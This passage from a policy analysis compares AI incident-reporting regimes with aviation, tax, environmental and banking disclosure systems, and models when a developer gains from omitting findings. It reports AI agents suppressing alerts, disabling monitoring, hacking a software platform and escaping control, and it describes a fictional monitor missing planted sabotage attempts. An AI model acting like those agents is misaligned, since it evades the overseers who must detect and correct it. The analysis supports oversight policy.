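American companies that suffer a cyberattack have faced a larger version of this problem for years. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, a 2023 review, the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 agencies administered 45 federal reporting requirements and that agencies had proposed seven more. The rules differ in what counts as an incident and when the reporting period begins. A bank must notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred, while a listed company must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material.

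The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model deadline of 72 hours, a common form and a study of a single reporting portal. It also asked Congress to remove legal obstacles to common rules and to protect the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Most of the existing reporting duties would remain, so a company would still report to each agency, but it could send them all the same text.

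The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Other federal agencies that receive incident reports must pass them to CISA within a day. A company can skip the CISA report if it has sent a substantially similar one to another agency that has an agreement to share it with CISA.

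CIRCIA combines this sharing with protections for companies that report. Reports are exempt from public-records laws, and filing one does not waive legal privilege. Regulators generally may not penalize a company based on information they obtained solely through its report to CISA. The reporting sections of the California and New York AI laws do not address privilege or how a recipient may use a report.

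These duties do not bind anyone until CISA issues a final rule. It published a draft in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then moved its target to May 2026. Congress decided in 2022 that reports would go to one main recipient. Much of the argument since then has been over which companies and incidents the rule should cover, and a shared portal does not resolve that.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A company would file once through a system run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which would send the information to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers the incident-reporting duties in five laws, including those on data protection, network security and the digital resilience of banks. It does not cover the AI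 Act, so a developer whose model weights were stolen along with customers' personal data would still have to notify the AI Office separately.

Frontier developers report to far fewer agencies than banks do. Sending a short incident report to four or five offices costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, particularly if it draws each report from one core assessment. Saving developers work is therefore a weak reason for agencies to share AI reports with each other. A better reason is that an agency may otherwise never receive the information.

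### Recipients that cannot punish

In some industries the most informative reports go to a body with no power over the people who write them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines' pilots.

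The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a named report. Analysts read it, call the writer if they have questions, and then remove the name and other identifying details before adding it to a public database. The writer gets back a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later discovers the same event independently, it may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspension, provided the person:

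- filed within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- has had no FAA violation in the previous five years.

Accidents and crimes fall outside the protection, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. The reports are useful for finding hazards, such as a confusing chart that several crews have misread, but they can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and the offer of protection gives people who fear a penalty an extra reason to report. Once NASA has removed the names, nobody can check a detail with the person who wrote a report. NASA can alert the FAA to a danger but cannot make it act.

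SafeOCS applies a similar idea to offshore oil and gas. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics collects reports for the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the offshore regulator. A federal statistics law allows the statisticians to use identifiable information only for statistical purposes. An employee who discloses it can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The regulator receives totals and trends, and cannot use an individual report to take action against a company.

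SafeOCS also shows that companies can be legally required to report to a body that keeps their reports confidential. Companies may report near misses voluntarily, but they must report failures of critical equipment such as blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. In 2017, operators reported more than 1,000 such failures. Because of this confidentiality, the regulator cannot learn from SafeOCS which operator has the worst record.

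The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but frontier developers are so few that their identities would be harder to conceal. A body that copied ASRS for AI would therefore have to rely on limits on how officials may use a report. It would probably work best with reports from individual engineers, whose position is closer to a pilot's than a company's is. For example, an engineer who had disabled a monitor by mistake could describe the error without expecting the report to reach a prosecutor.

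California's emergency office is a little like NASA's aviation safety reporting program in that it collects reports but cannot sue. But both it and DIGIT can pass an incident report to an attorney general, who can sue. A developer's lawyers will therefore review every draft report as though a prosecutor will read it.

### When a second reader changes the first document

The US tax system offers some evidence on whether this affects what companies write. Since 2007, American accounting rules have required companies to disclose the reserves they set aside for tax benefits that the authorities might reject. A company that claims $10 million and thinks it might lose $4 million adds $4 million to its reserves. The public disclosure shows only the total, which combines claims in many countries, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot tell from it which reserves concern American taxes.

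In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form on which large companies must list and describe every federal tax position for which they have recorded a reserve. They must also list any position they expect to litigate, even without a reserve. Recording a reserve in accounts written for investors therefore also leads to a disclosure to the IRS.

*Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting* (Towery, 2017) examined what companies did next. Earlier researchers could not tell whether reserves fell because companies had stopped making doubtful claims or because they had kept making them and changed their accounts. Only confidential tax returns could show which had happened, and the IRS gave Towery access to them.

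The study combined those returns with public accounts and the IRS's register of reserves for 2007 to 2011. Companies with at least $100 million in assets had to file the form starting in 2010, while smaller ones did not have to file until 2012 or later. Towery could therefore compare large companies before and after the change, and with companies that did not yet have to file. Towery used federal tax payments to measure how much companies were claiming and reserves to measure how much doubt they reported.

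Reserves fell, but companies did not claim fewer tax benefits. The fall was larger among companies under continual IRS audit, which had the most reason to expect follow-up on the form. Towery concludes that some firms changed their accounts to avoid describing positions to the IRS. Outside auditors did not prevent this, although a company had to persuade its auditor that a position needed no reserve.

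Companies may instead have cut their reserves because they had been setting aside too much. Manlove (2025) notes that before Schedule UTP, reserves were too high compared with what companies eventually paid in settlements, and predicted later tax payments poorly. Wu (2022), in *Do Private Tax Disclosures Affect the Quality of Public Financial Reporting?*, finds that companies went from reserving too much to reserving an adequate amount, and that the figures became more accurate. If a company had set aside $6 million for a claim likely to cost $4 million, cutting the reserve would make its accounts more accurate without changing its tax return. Towery also found that reserves fell without a change in tax returns.

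Towery's result for companies under continual audit doesn't settle the matter, because a company that expects questions has more reason both to hide a position and to correct a careless estimate. Some firms may have hidden positions while others corrected estimates. In a University of Tennessee dissertation, Harding finds that as companies reported more on their tax returns, they voluntarily disclosed less detail to investors. The total in a company's accounts could therefore be more accurate even if the company's explanation of it is less informative.

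The people who fill in the form also have reason to be guarded. The Journal of Accountancy describes a preparer's dilemma, in which a full description might waive legal privilege but too little detail might bring penalties. A lawyer reviewing Pellworm's account of why the monitor failed would face a similar choice.

Schedule UTP is an imperfect test of forwarding because the IRS gains tax revenue from what it learns, whereas DIGIT gains nothing from finding a risk at Pellworm. The two cases are more alike in what triggers disclosure. A developer that has not assessed a risk has nothing to put in a summary of "any assessment", just as a company with no reserve usually had nothing to list on the form. If Pellworm's managers feared where a summary might go, their safest course would be to leave an awkward question unexamined, and no reader of the summary would see that anything was missing.

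### How widely to share

Sharing is most valuable when two agencies have different information about the same incident. Pellworm reported its stolen weights to the AI Office on September 18, 2027, before any state was entitled to a report. If DIGIT had later received a summary that did not mention the theft, a copy of the European report would have led it to ask why. When two agencies already receive identical summaries, sharing them adds little except a chance to compare the agencies' reactions.

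Each agency that receives a filing also adds a risk of exposure. If each had a 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten agencies would be almost 10 percent. Even an agency that specializes in security can be breached. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it had to warn the companies that someone might have read the files.

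Incident reports should circulate more widely than quarterly summaries. They are short, another agency may be able to prevent harm by acting on them, and they lose much of their value within days. DIGIT could forward Pellworm's report on August 6 to every agency able to check other developers, leaving out how the monitor works. The quarterly summaries are longer, less urgent and more useful to a thief, so DIGIT should send them only to an agency that can explain what it would do with them and keep them secret under its own law. Summaries would then not go automatically to every state, but Narayan's platform could still deliver the few that were needed. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a state attorney general who opted in would receive both kinds of document.

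DIGIT could encourage developers to write less guardedly by publishing its forwarding policy, recording every recipient, and telling the developer after it forwards a filing, unless that would harm an investigation. Pellworm's lawyers could then plan for three known readers instead of an unlimited number. To address the problem that Schedule UTP exposed, the state would also have to ask for some facts whether or not the developer had assessed them. If a form required the date of the last monitoring test, Pellworm would have to disclose that it had not run one, even if it had written no assessment to summarize.

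## What a developer gains and loses by reporting candidly

In May 2027 Pellworm, the fictional developer, learned that its monitor had caught only 41 of 50 planted sabotage attempts. It told DIGIT and California's emergency office, as it had promised. Keeping that promise required Pellworm to stop P5's unsupervised runs, answer officials' questions and create a document that a plaintiff could later use in court. If it had left the result out of its next summary, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

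### When silence is cheaper

Let D be everything the developer would lose by disclosing a bad finding, F everything it would lose if someone discovered the omission of that finding, and q the chance of that discovery. A developer that cares only about money will disclose when D is less than q × F.

Suppose that n agencies receive the same summary and that each has an independent chance p of noticing the omission. The chance that at least one notices is q = 1 − (1 − p)^n. If three agencies each have a 10 percent chance, q is 1 − 0.9^3 = 0.271. A $1 million penalty then deters only omissions that save the developer less than $271,000. A few days without P5 on the training computers could easily cost Pellworm more than that.

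Each agency may also review a report less carefully because it has other work to do and knows that two others have the same document. If each agency's chance of catching an omission, p, falls to 0.03, the chance that at least one catches it, q, is about 0.087, and the threshold drops to about $87,000. A single agency with a 10 percent chance would have deterred omissions worth up to $100,000. Three agencies do better than one only if each keeps p above about 0.034, roughly a third of the single agency's chance.

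### Daily penalties, reputation and lawsuits

The table shows the largest disclosure cost a developer would accept under different assumptions about F. It assumes courts impose the maximum penalty, which they often don't.

| What the developer loses if caught | F | One agency, p = 0.10 | Three agencies, p = 0.10 | Three agencies, p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $271,000 | $87,000 |
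| New York maximum for a later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $813,000 | $262,000 |
| $1 million a day for 90 days, as in the FRONTIER Act | $90 million | $9 million | $24.4 million | $7.9 million |
| $1 million penalty plus $50 million in lost business | $51 million | $5.1 million | $13.8 million | $4.5 million |

Daily penalties have by far the largest effect, but they also discourage a developer from correcting an omission late. Suppose Pellworm has a 27.1 percent chance of being caught at the end of 90 days and otherwise pays nothing. If it reports the omission on day 30, it owes $30 million. If it stays silent, its expected penalty is $24.4 million. From day 25 onward, silence is cheaper even if disclosure does the company no other harm. Congress could remove this problem by cancelling the accumulated penalty when a developer corrects its own filing.

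Sharing findings between agencies also raises F. If each of three states fines Pellworm only for an omission its own staff find, the expected total is 3 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $300,000. If any state that finds the omission tells the other two and all three impose the fine, the expected total is $813,000.

Reputation affects both F and D. A company that customers catch hiding a weakness may lose more business than one that admits it, which increases F. But the weakness itself may frighten customers, which increases D. If news of the monitor's poor score would cost Pellworm $20 million in sales, Pellworm would not publish it even if it faced the $51 million loss in the table's last row. A confidential filing avoids most of that cost, so a developer has reason to tell an agency things it would keep out of a public report.

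Lawsuits can outweigh the statutory penalty. If someone harmed by P5 had a claim worth $20 million, and Pellworm's admission raised the plaintiff's chance of winning from 5 to 20 percent, the admission would cost Pellworm an expected $3 million. With q at 0.271, F would have to exceed $11 million for disclosure to be worthwhile. But concealment also carries legal risk, because a jury may award much more against a company that knew of a danger and hid it.

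### What the arithmetic leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that the agencies' chances of noticing an omission are independent. Pellworm sends New York and California the same ten pages, and if one reader overlooks a vague sentence, the next probably will too. If the agencies always noticed or missed an omission together, q would stay at 0.10 however many received the summary.

An omission that is noticed may also go unpunished. If an office notices one omission in ten and refers half of those to the attorney general, who sues over half of the referrals, the developer faces a 2.5 percent chance of a penalty from that state. With three such states, q is about 0.073. Even that may be too high for internal-use summaries, since neither California nor New York requires its office to review them.

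The model also assumes that the developer already has the finding. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) showed that a seller with verifiable information may disclose it even when there is no penalty for withholding it. If buyers know that the seller has a test score, they take silence to mean a bad one. The seller with the second-worst score therefore publishes it to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on up the scale. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that this reasoning fails when buyers can't tell whether the seller ran the test at all. A summary of "any assessment" likewise leaves agencies unable to tell whether a developer ran a particular test.

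Some gains from candor are hard to value in money. DIGIT might know how another developer fixed the same problem. An agency may also be readier to believe Pellworm's favorable reports if Pellworm has reported problems before, which could save it weeks of questions after an incident. Managers also have motives other than money. The head of monitoring, who signs for the test results, risks her career if she signs something misleading, and she or a colleague could become a whistleblower.

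### A lower price for owning up

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proposed charging people who report their own violations slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. Violators then prefer to report, and the law deters violations almost as well as before because the expected penalty is nearly the same. The authority no longer has to investigate those who come forward, and violators who dislike risk benefit from exchanging an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

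If Pellworm had let P5 run unsupervised for a week after the May result, it would have broken its own framework and so violated the statute. Reporting the breach could make a $1 million penalty certain. Hiding it would carry a 27.1 percent chance of two such penalties, one for the breach and one for a misleading summary, for an expected $542,000. If the state charged only $500,000 for a self-reported breach, Pellworm would do better to report, provided its other costs of disclosure were below $42,000. A much larger discount would bring in more reports but would also make the breach itself cheaper.

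Reporting has a further benefit when the harm is still under way. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that violators who report can repair the damage at once, while those who hide have little reason to start repairs that might draw attention.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency has offered a discount of this kind since the 1990s. Its Audit Policy lets it waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the agency had recently inspected or penalized them, or had singled them out for closer scrutiny. The paper found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but no evidence that laws making companies' internal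 audits privileged did so. These are correlations, and environmental inspectors can sample a river without the company's help, while agencies would need a developer's help to test an unreleased model. Still, the pattern suggests that a discount works best when a company thinks it may soon be inspected.

The state AI laws include no such discount. A prosecutor may seek a smaller penalty when a developer has been open, but none has offered to, so Pellworm's lawyers can't plan on it.

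### Several agencies and one developer

Even if DIGIT announced a discount, it would bind only DIGIT. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals, parties who each want something done, simultaneously trying to influence the one agent who does it. The agent responds to the sum of their rewards and penalties, so no single principal controls the agent's incentives. Suppose DIGIT's discount is worth $400,000 to a developer that admits a breach. If the admission also exposes the developer to an extra $600,000 in expected penalties in California, the developer loses a net $200,000 by admitting the breach, so DIGIT's discount is too small to encourage it to do so.

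Bernheim and Whinston found that principals acting separately get the efficient result if and only if together they could achieve it at the same cost as if they observed the agent directly. That condition can hold when the agent is indifferent to risk, but it is unlikely to hold for frontier developers, whose conduct is largely hidden and whose lawyers worry about rare, very large losses. The principals in their model also pay for the incentives they offer, whereas an attorney general who seeks a larger fine loses almost nothing when this makes developers more guarded toward other agencies. The two state offices could avoid the conflict with a joint discount, but only if their attorneys general also agreed to it.

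Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, examined how hard each agency works when several have the same job. An older argument held that duplication makes government more reliable, as a second engine does for an aircraft, but officials, unlike engines, may do less when others share their task. Ting found that duplicate agencies help a legislature most when their aims differ from its own, because a second agency may act where the first would not. If even one agency already shares the legislature's aims, duplication adds little and can make things worse, since each agency leaves the demanding work to the others.

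The incentive to slacken is smaller than one might expect. If an agency working alone raises p, its chance of catching an omission, from 0.03 to 0.10, the omission is 7 percentage points more likely to be caught. If two other agencies already have a 10 percent chance each, the same effort adds 5.7 points, because they would sometimes have caught the omission anyway. This fall of about a fifth in the value of careful work would hardly make an agency with enough staff stop reading. But it could matter a great deal to an emergency office deciding whether to hire its first AI specialist, especially if New York, where developers pay for the reviewing office, already has several.

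Ting's distinction also applies to the FRONTIER Act. State readers might add little if the federal office cared about catastrophic risk as much as Congress did, but a great deal if a later administration neglected the reports. Congress can't know which it will get, and that uncertainty is a stronger reason to keep several recipients than the extra detection calculated from the formula.

### Reports that bury what matters

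Banking shows what can go wrong if a legislature responds to all this by making F enormous. Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. They face heavy fines for failing to report, but hardly any penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how fines for missed cases affect a bank's reporting of suspicious transactions. The bank sees how suspicious each transaction looks, while the government sees only the reports and can investigate a limited number. If the fine is moderate, the bank reports the transactions that worry it most. As the fine rises, the bank also reports less suspicious ones. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the reports no longer help the government choose which transactions to investigate.

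In a made-up example, 10 of a bank's 1,000 transactions involve laundered money, and investigators can examine 20. If the fine for failing to report laundering is moderate, the bank reports the 20 most suspicious transactions, which include 8 of the 10, and investigators find all 8. If the fine is very high, the bank reports all 1,000. The reports now include every case of laundering, but investigators who pick 20 at random will find an average of only 0.2 cases. The bank also has less reason to study its customers, since it reports every transaction anyway.

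American banks filed about 160,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and more than 500,000 in 2005. Takáts noted that money-laundering prosecutions fell as reporting grew. That fits the model, though prosecutors' priorities also changed after September 2001. In fiscal year 2023, the U.S. Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million reports from all kinds of financial companies.

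Sources disagree about how many of these reports anyone uses. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) surveyed 19 institutions, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. That figure may understate their use, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and the institute represents banks, which would like to file less. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) reported that about 10 percent of reports in the EU led to further investigation. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), however, estimated that 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' filings in investigations. Investigators can search the archive for a name they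 already have, so a report that nobody read when it arrived may help years later. Such an archive is less useful for warning officials about a danger they haven't thought of.

Under the present definitions, there are too few frontier developers to flood an agency with separate filings. They are more likely to file defensively by padding a single report. Pellworm, for example, could describe forty remote risks in identical language and mention slow sabotage in the thirty-first. Nobody could accuse it of omitting the risk, but a reviewer with only an afternoon to read the report might never reach it.

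Takáts recommended smaller fines and a fee for each report. A fee makes little sense for a dozen summaries a year, but agencies could require developers to rank what they report. If Pellworm had to put the three findings that most weakened its conclusion on the first page, a misleading ranking would be easier to challenge than an overlong list. Developers will need to rank their voluntary disclosures too. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a framework that OpenAI published on September 16, 2026, under which the company would lean toward disclosing incidents even when unsure of their significance. That is a good rule for completeness, but readers will also need to know which incidents worry the company most.

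### Enforcement so far

By late November 2026 nobody had announced a penalty, settlement or court judgment under SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force. The public record therefore consists of allegations and one agency's view that a particular report was not due.

| Allegation or question | Who raised it | Legal basis | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | SB 53 | OpenAI denies it; no public enforcement action |
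| OpenAI did not publish the risk levels in its framework for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | The Midas Project | SB 53 | OpenAI denies it; no public enforcement action |
| Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion | State legislators and journalists | SB 53 | The emergency office said the event did not meet the threshold |
| OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | California's Attorney General | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Lawsuit pending; no ruling |

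The first complaint concerned a model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to Fortune, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for any model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous.

The later complaints are about missing information. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage, says that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. The framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog, found no such ratings in the documents published for three releases. OpenAI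 had assessed those models under an older internal system, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to severe risks. The Midas Project objects that the older system has no separate category for loss of control.

OpenAI may have made the missing ratings without publishing them. The Attorney General could find out by asking for the assessments. If no ratings existed, the state would have a fairly simple case that the company broke its framework. Otherwise, the dispute would be about how much of an assessment a transparency report has to summarize.

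California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute rather than SB 53, according to the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a framework violation. SB 53 could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, which lets California plaintiffs bring in breaches of other statutes. But the state does not need to prove that OpenAI missed a filing.

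*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised Governor Newsom, before SB 53 passed, that existing authorities might be able to deal with harms that a reporting system uncovered. Bonta is using existing law in that way, but much of his information came from investigators' demands, OpenAI's publications and outside researchers rather than such a system.

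The penalties also differ. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under the same law and a related one on false advertising, by counting individual marketing communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, and either could cost it far more than the penalties.

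A developer's disclosures can be used against it. According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the higher figure counts cases the company itself reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. No AI reporting law required OpenAI to publish every loss of control, so the gap of more than 50 incidents is not in itself a violation. It could, however, support the claim that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

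The case also uses OpenAI's voluntary publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites the company's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers will notice that both findings were used against the company that published them.

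But Bonta also blames OpenAI for disclosing too little. He alleges that it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI disputes this, and no court has decided which account is right. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

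California's lawsuit against OpenAI is weak evidence that candor gets companies sued. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but Attorney General Bonta has not announced a suit against either. The size of the Hugging Face attack is a more obvious reason for the suit than OpenAI's openness about it.

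Litigation could also raise q. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to keep its records on the attack. Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of an incident that brings subpoenas, and investigators then have a 90 percent chance of finding any earlier omission. With three careless agencies, q would rise from about 9 to 25 percent. A developer that expected no serious incident would leave this out of its calculation. Its monitoring results are the best evidence of whether that expectation is justified.

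New York can settle one of these uncertainties before it brings its first case. The Attorney General's new ASSET unit will develop policy proposals as well as pursue violations, according to EconoTimes. Before the first quarterly summaries arrive in 2027, the unit could publish how much it will reduce the penalties it seeks from a developer that finds and corrects its own misleading report.

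## Evidence from banking on how supervisors affect disclosure

The disclosure model assigned each agency a probability, p, of noticing an omission, but did not include what determines p. An agency's staff, powers and aims presumably all affect it, but the frontier AI laws are too new to show how much. Banking has a much longer record. Several supervisors often oversee the same bank, and banks report the same figures every quarter, so researchers can compare what happens under different supervisors.

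### One set of disclosures, two supervisors

European banks must publish much of the same information about their risks under two sets of rules. IFRS 7, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2007, requires companies to explain the credit, liquidity and market risks of the financial instruments they hold. Pillar 3 is the public-disclosure part of the Basel framework, the international rules on bank capital. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the framework, says Pillar 3 aims to promote market discipline, meaning that investors who can compare banks' risks will put pressure on the riskier ones.

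The IFRS 7 and Pillar 3 disclosure rules both cover topics including overdue loans, collateral and how a bank manages its risks. They differ mainly in who enforces them. Auditors and securities regulators check compliance with IFRS 7, while bank supervisors check compliance with Pillar 3.

*A Tale of Two Supervisors* (Bischof, Daske and colleagues, 2022) used this overlap to test whether disclosure depends on which supervisor enforces the rules. The researchers scored European banks' reports on how many of the required risk disclosures they contained, before and after Pillar 3 took effect. Banks disclosed substantially more once Pillar 3 applied, even where IFRS 7 had already required the same information, so they can't have been complying fully with IFRS 7 before. The paper attributes the improvement to differences in the supervisors' capacity and incentives to enforce the rules. A bank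 supervisor already has examiners who know the bank, while a securities regulator oversees listed companies of every kind.

The timing is the weakest point, because Pillar 3 reached European banks in 2007 and 2008, just as the financial crisis began. Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2020) found in *Accounting for Financial Stability* that banks disclosed relatively little about the relevant risks before the crisis and more only after others had become worried about them. Some of the increase might therefore have happened without a new supervisor. The scoring also measures completeness much better than accuracy, since a bank could disclose every required item and still get the figures wrong.

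### Federal and state examiners taking turns

American banks can choose a state or national charter, and each comes with different supervisors. If banks with a lenient supervisor are weaker, the supervisor may have let them deteriorate, or weak banks may have chosen that supervisor. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found a way to distinguish these explanations in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

The Riegle Act of 1994 let state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, so that a bank would not face two examinations in one year. The examiners alternate every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, a federal examiner is no more likely than a state examiner to arrive when the bank is in trouble. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the two kinds of examiner at the same bank.

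Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and make it harder for the bank to get approval for a merger.

In data from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made 38 percent. The paper describes this as almost twice as many, though the ratio is closer to 1.6. The federal share was 73 percent where the Federal Reserve was the federal supervisor and 60 percent where the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was. State examiners partly reversed the downgrades by making 55 percent of the upgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgment.

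Banks themselves also reported more overdue and nonperforming loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios during periods of federal supervision. The effects were small. Each extra quarter of federal oversight moved the figures by 3 to 5 percent of a standard deviation for the same bank. Borrowers don't stop paying because a federal examiner takes over, so the extra bad loans were probably ones that banks had been slow to recognize. Some of the figures began to change before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a tougher examination.

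Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what each bank's rating should have been, so the federal examiners may have been too harsh. But they found that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and that banks with a wider gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to fail later. These are correlations, however, and the rotation between federal and state examiners does not rule out other differences between states as an explanation.

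The sample is also narrow. Only banks that already had a rating of 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, and in 1996 average assets were $95 million for banks under the FDIC and $160 million for those under the Federal Reserve. Two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks when the first version appeared, according to the addresses on a comment letter from the state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012). Their employment doesn't affect the examination schedule, but it is relevant because the Federal Reserve is one of the supervisors in the comparison.

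### When supervisors make banks correct their accounts

A restatement informs the public because the bank has to correct figures it has already reported. CAMELS ratings are confidential, so a strict rating does not have this effect by itself.

Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) measured how strictly regulators enforced capital requirements and compared how often stricter and more lenient regulators made banks restate their quarterly reports (*Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*). According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the study covered American commercial banks from 2001 through 2010 and concentrated on errors that overstated banks' capital.

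Stricter regulators were more likely to enforce restatements. The effect was strongest before economic downturns and at banks with riskier assets, where an overstatement would do the most damage. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that strict regulators prefer to keep bad news quiet to avoid destabilizing banks.

The number of restatements is an awkward measure of honesty because it depends on both how many banks misreport and how many of those the regulator catches. Suppose a lenient and a strict regulator each oversee 100 banks. Under the lenient regulator, 20 banks overstate their capital and the regulator catches 4. Under the strict one, 10 banks do and the regulator catches 8. The strict regulator has twice as many restatements and leaves only 2 false reports uncorrected, compared with 16. But if its reputation deterred all but 3 banks from misreporting, it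 would have at most 3 restatements and, by that measure, would look less effective than the lenient one.

A regulator can demand a restatement only if the bank has broken a rule. Accounting rules let managers judge how much to set aside for loans that may go bad, so a bank can be optimistic without breaking any of them. Bischof, Elfers and Rudolf (2024) point out in *Can Supervisors Enforce Transparent Reporting When The Rules Leave Room for Management Discretion?* that supervisors cannot use formal enforcement in such cases and have to rely on informal pressure.

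Banking research has examined the Asset Quality Review, in which the European Central Bank and national supervisors went through the loan books of 130 banks in 2014. The supervisors valued the assets about €48 billion lower than the banks had, and each bank learned from this how cautious they wanted it to be. An agency reading a frontier developer's report may also disagree with the developer's judgment. If Pellworm, the fictional developer, calls its remaining risk acceptable and gives reasons, officials may disagree without being able to show that it has broken the law.

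### Banks' own estimates of risk

Whether a loan is overdue is a matter of fact, but a bank estimates its future losses with its own model. Under the Basel rules, some of these estimates determine how much capital the bank must hold, so it can save money by understating its risks.

One such estimate is value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99 percent level means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on its trading on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors call a loss above the estimate an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should average about 0.6 exceptions a quarter. If exceptions occur independently, the chance of four or more in a quarter is about 0.4 percent.

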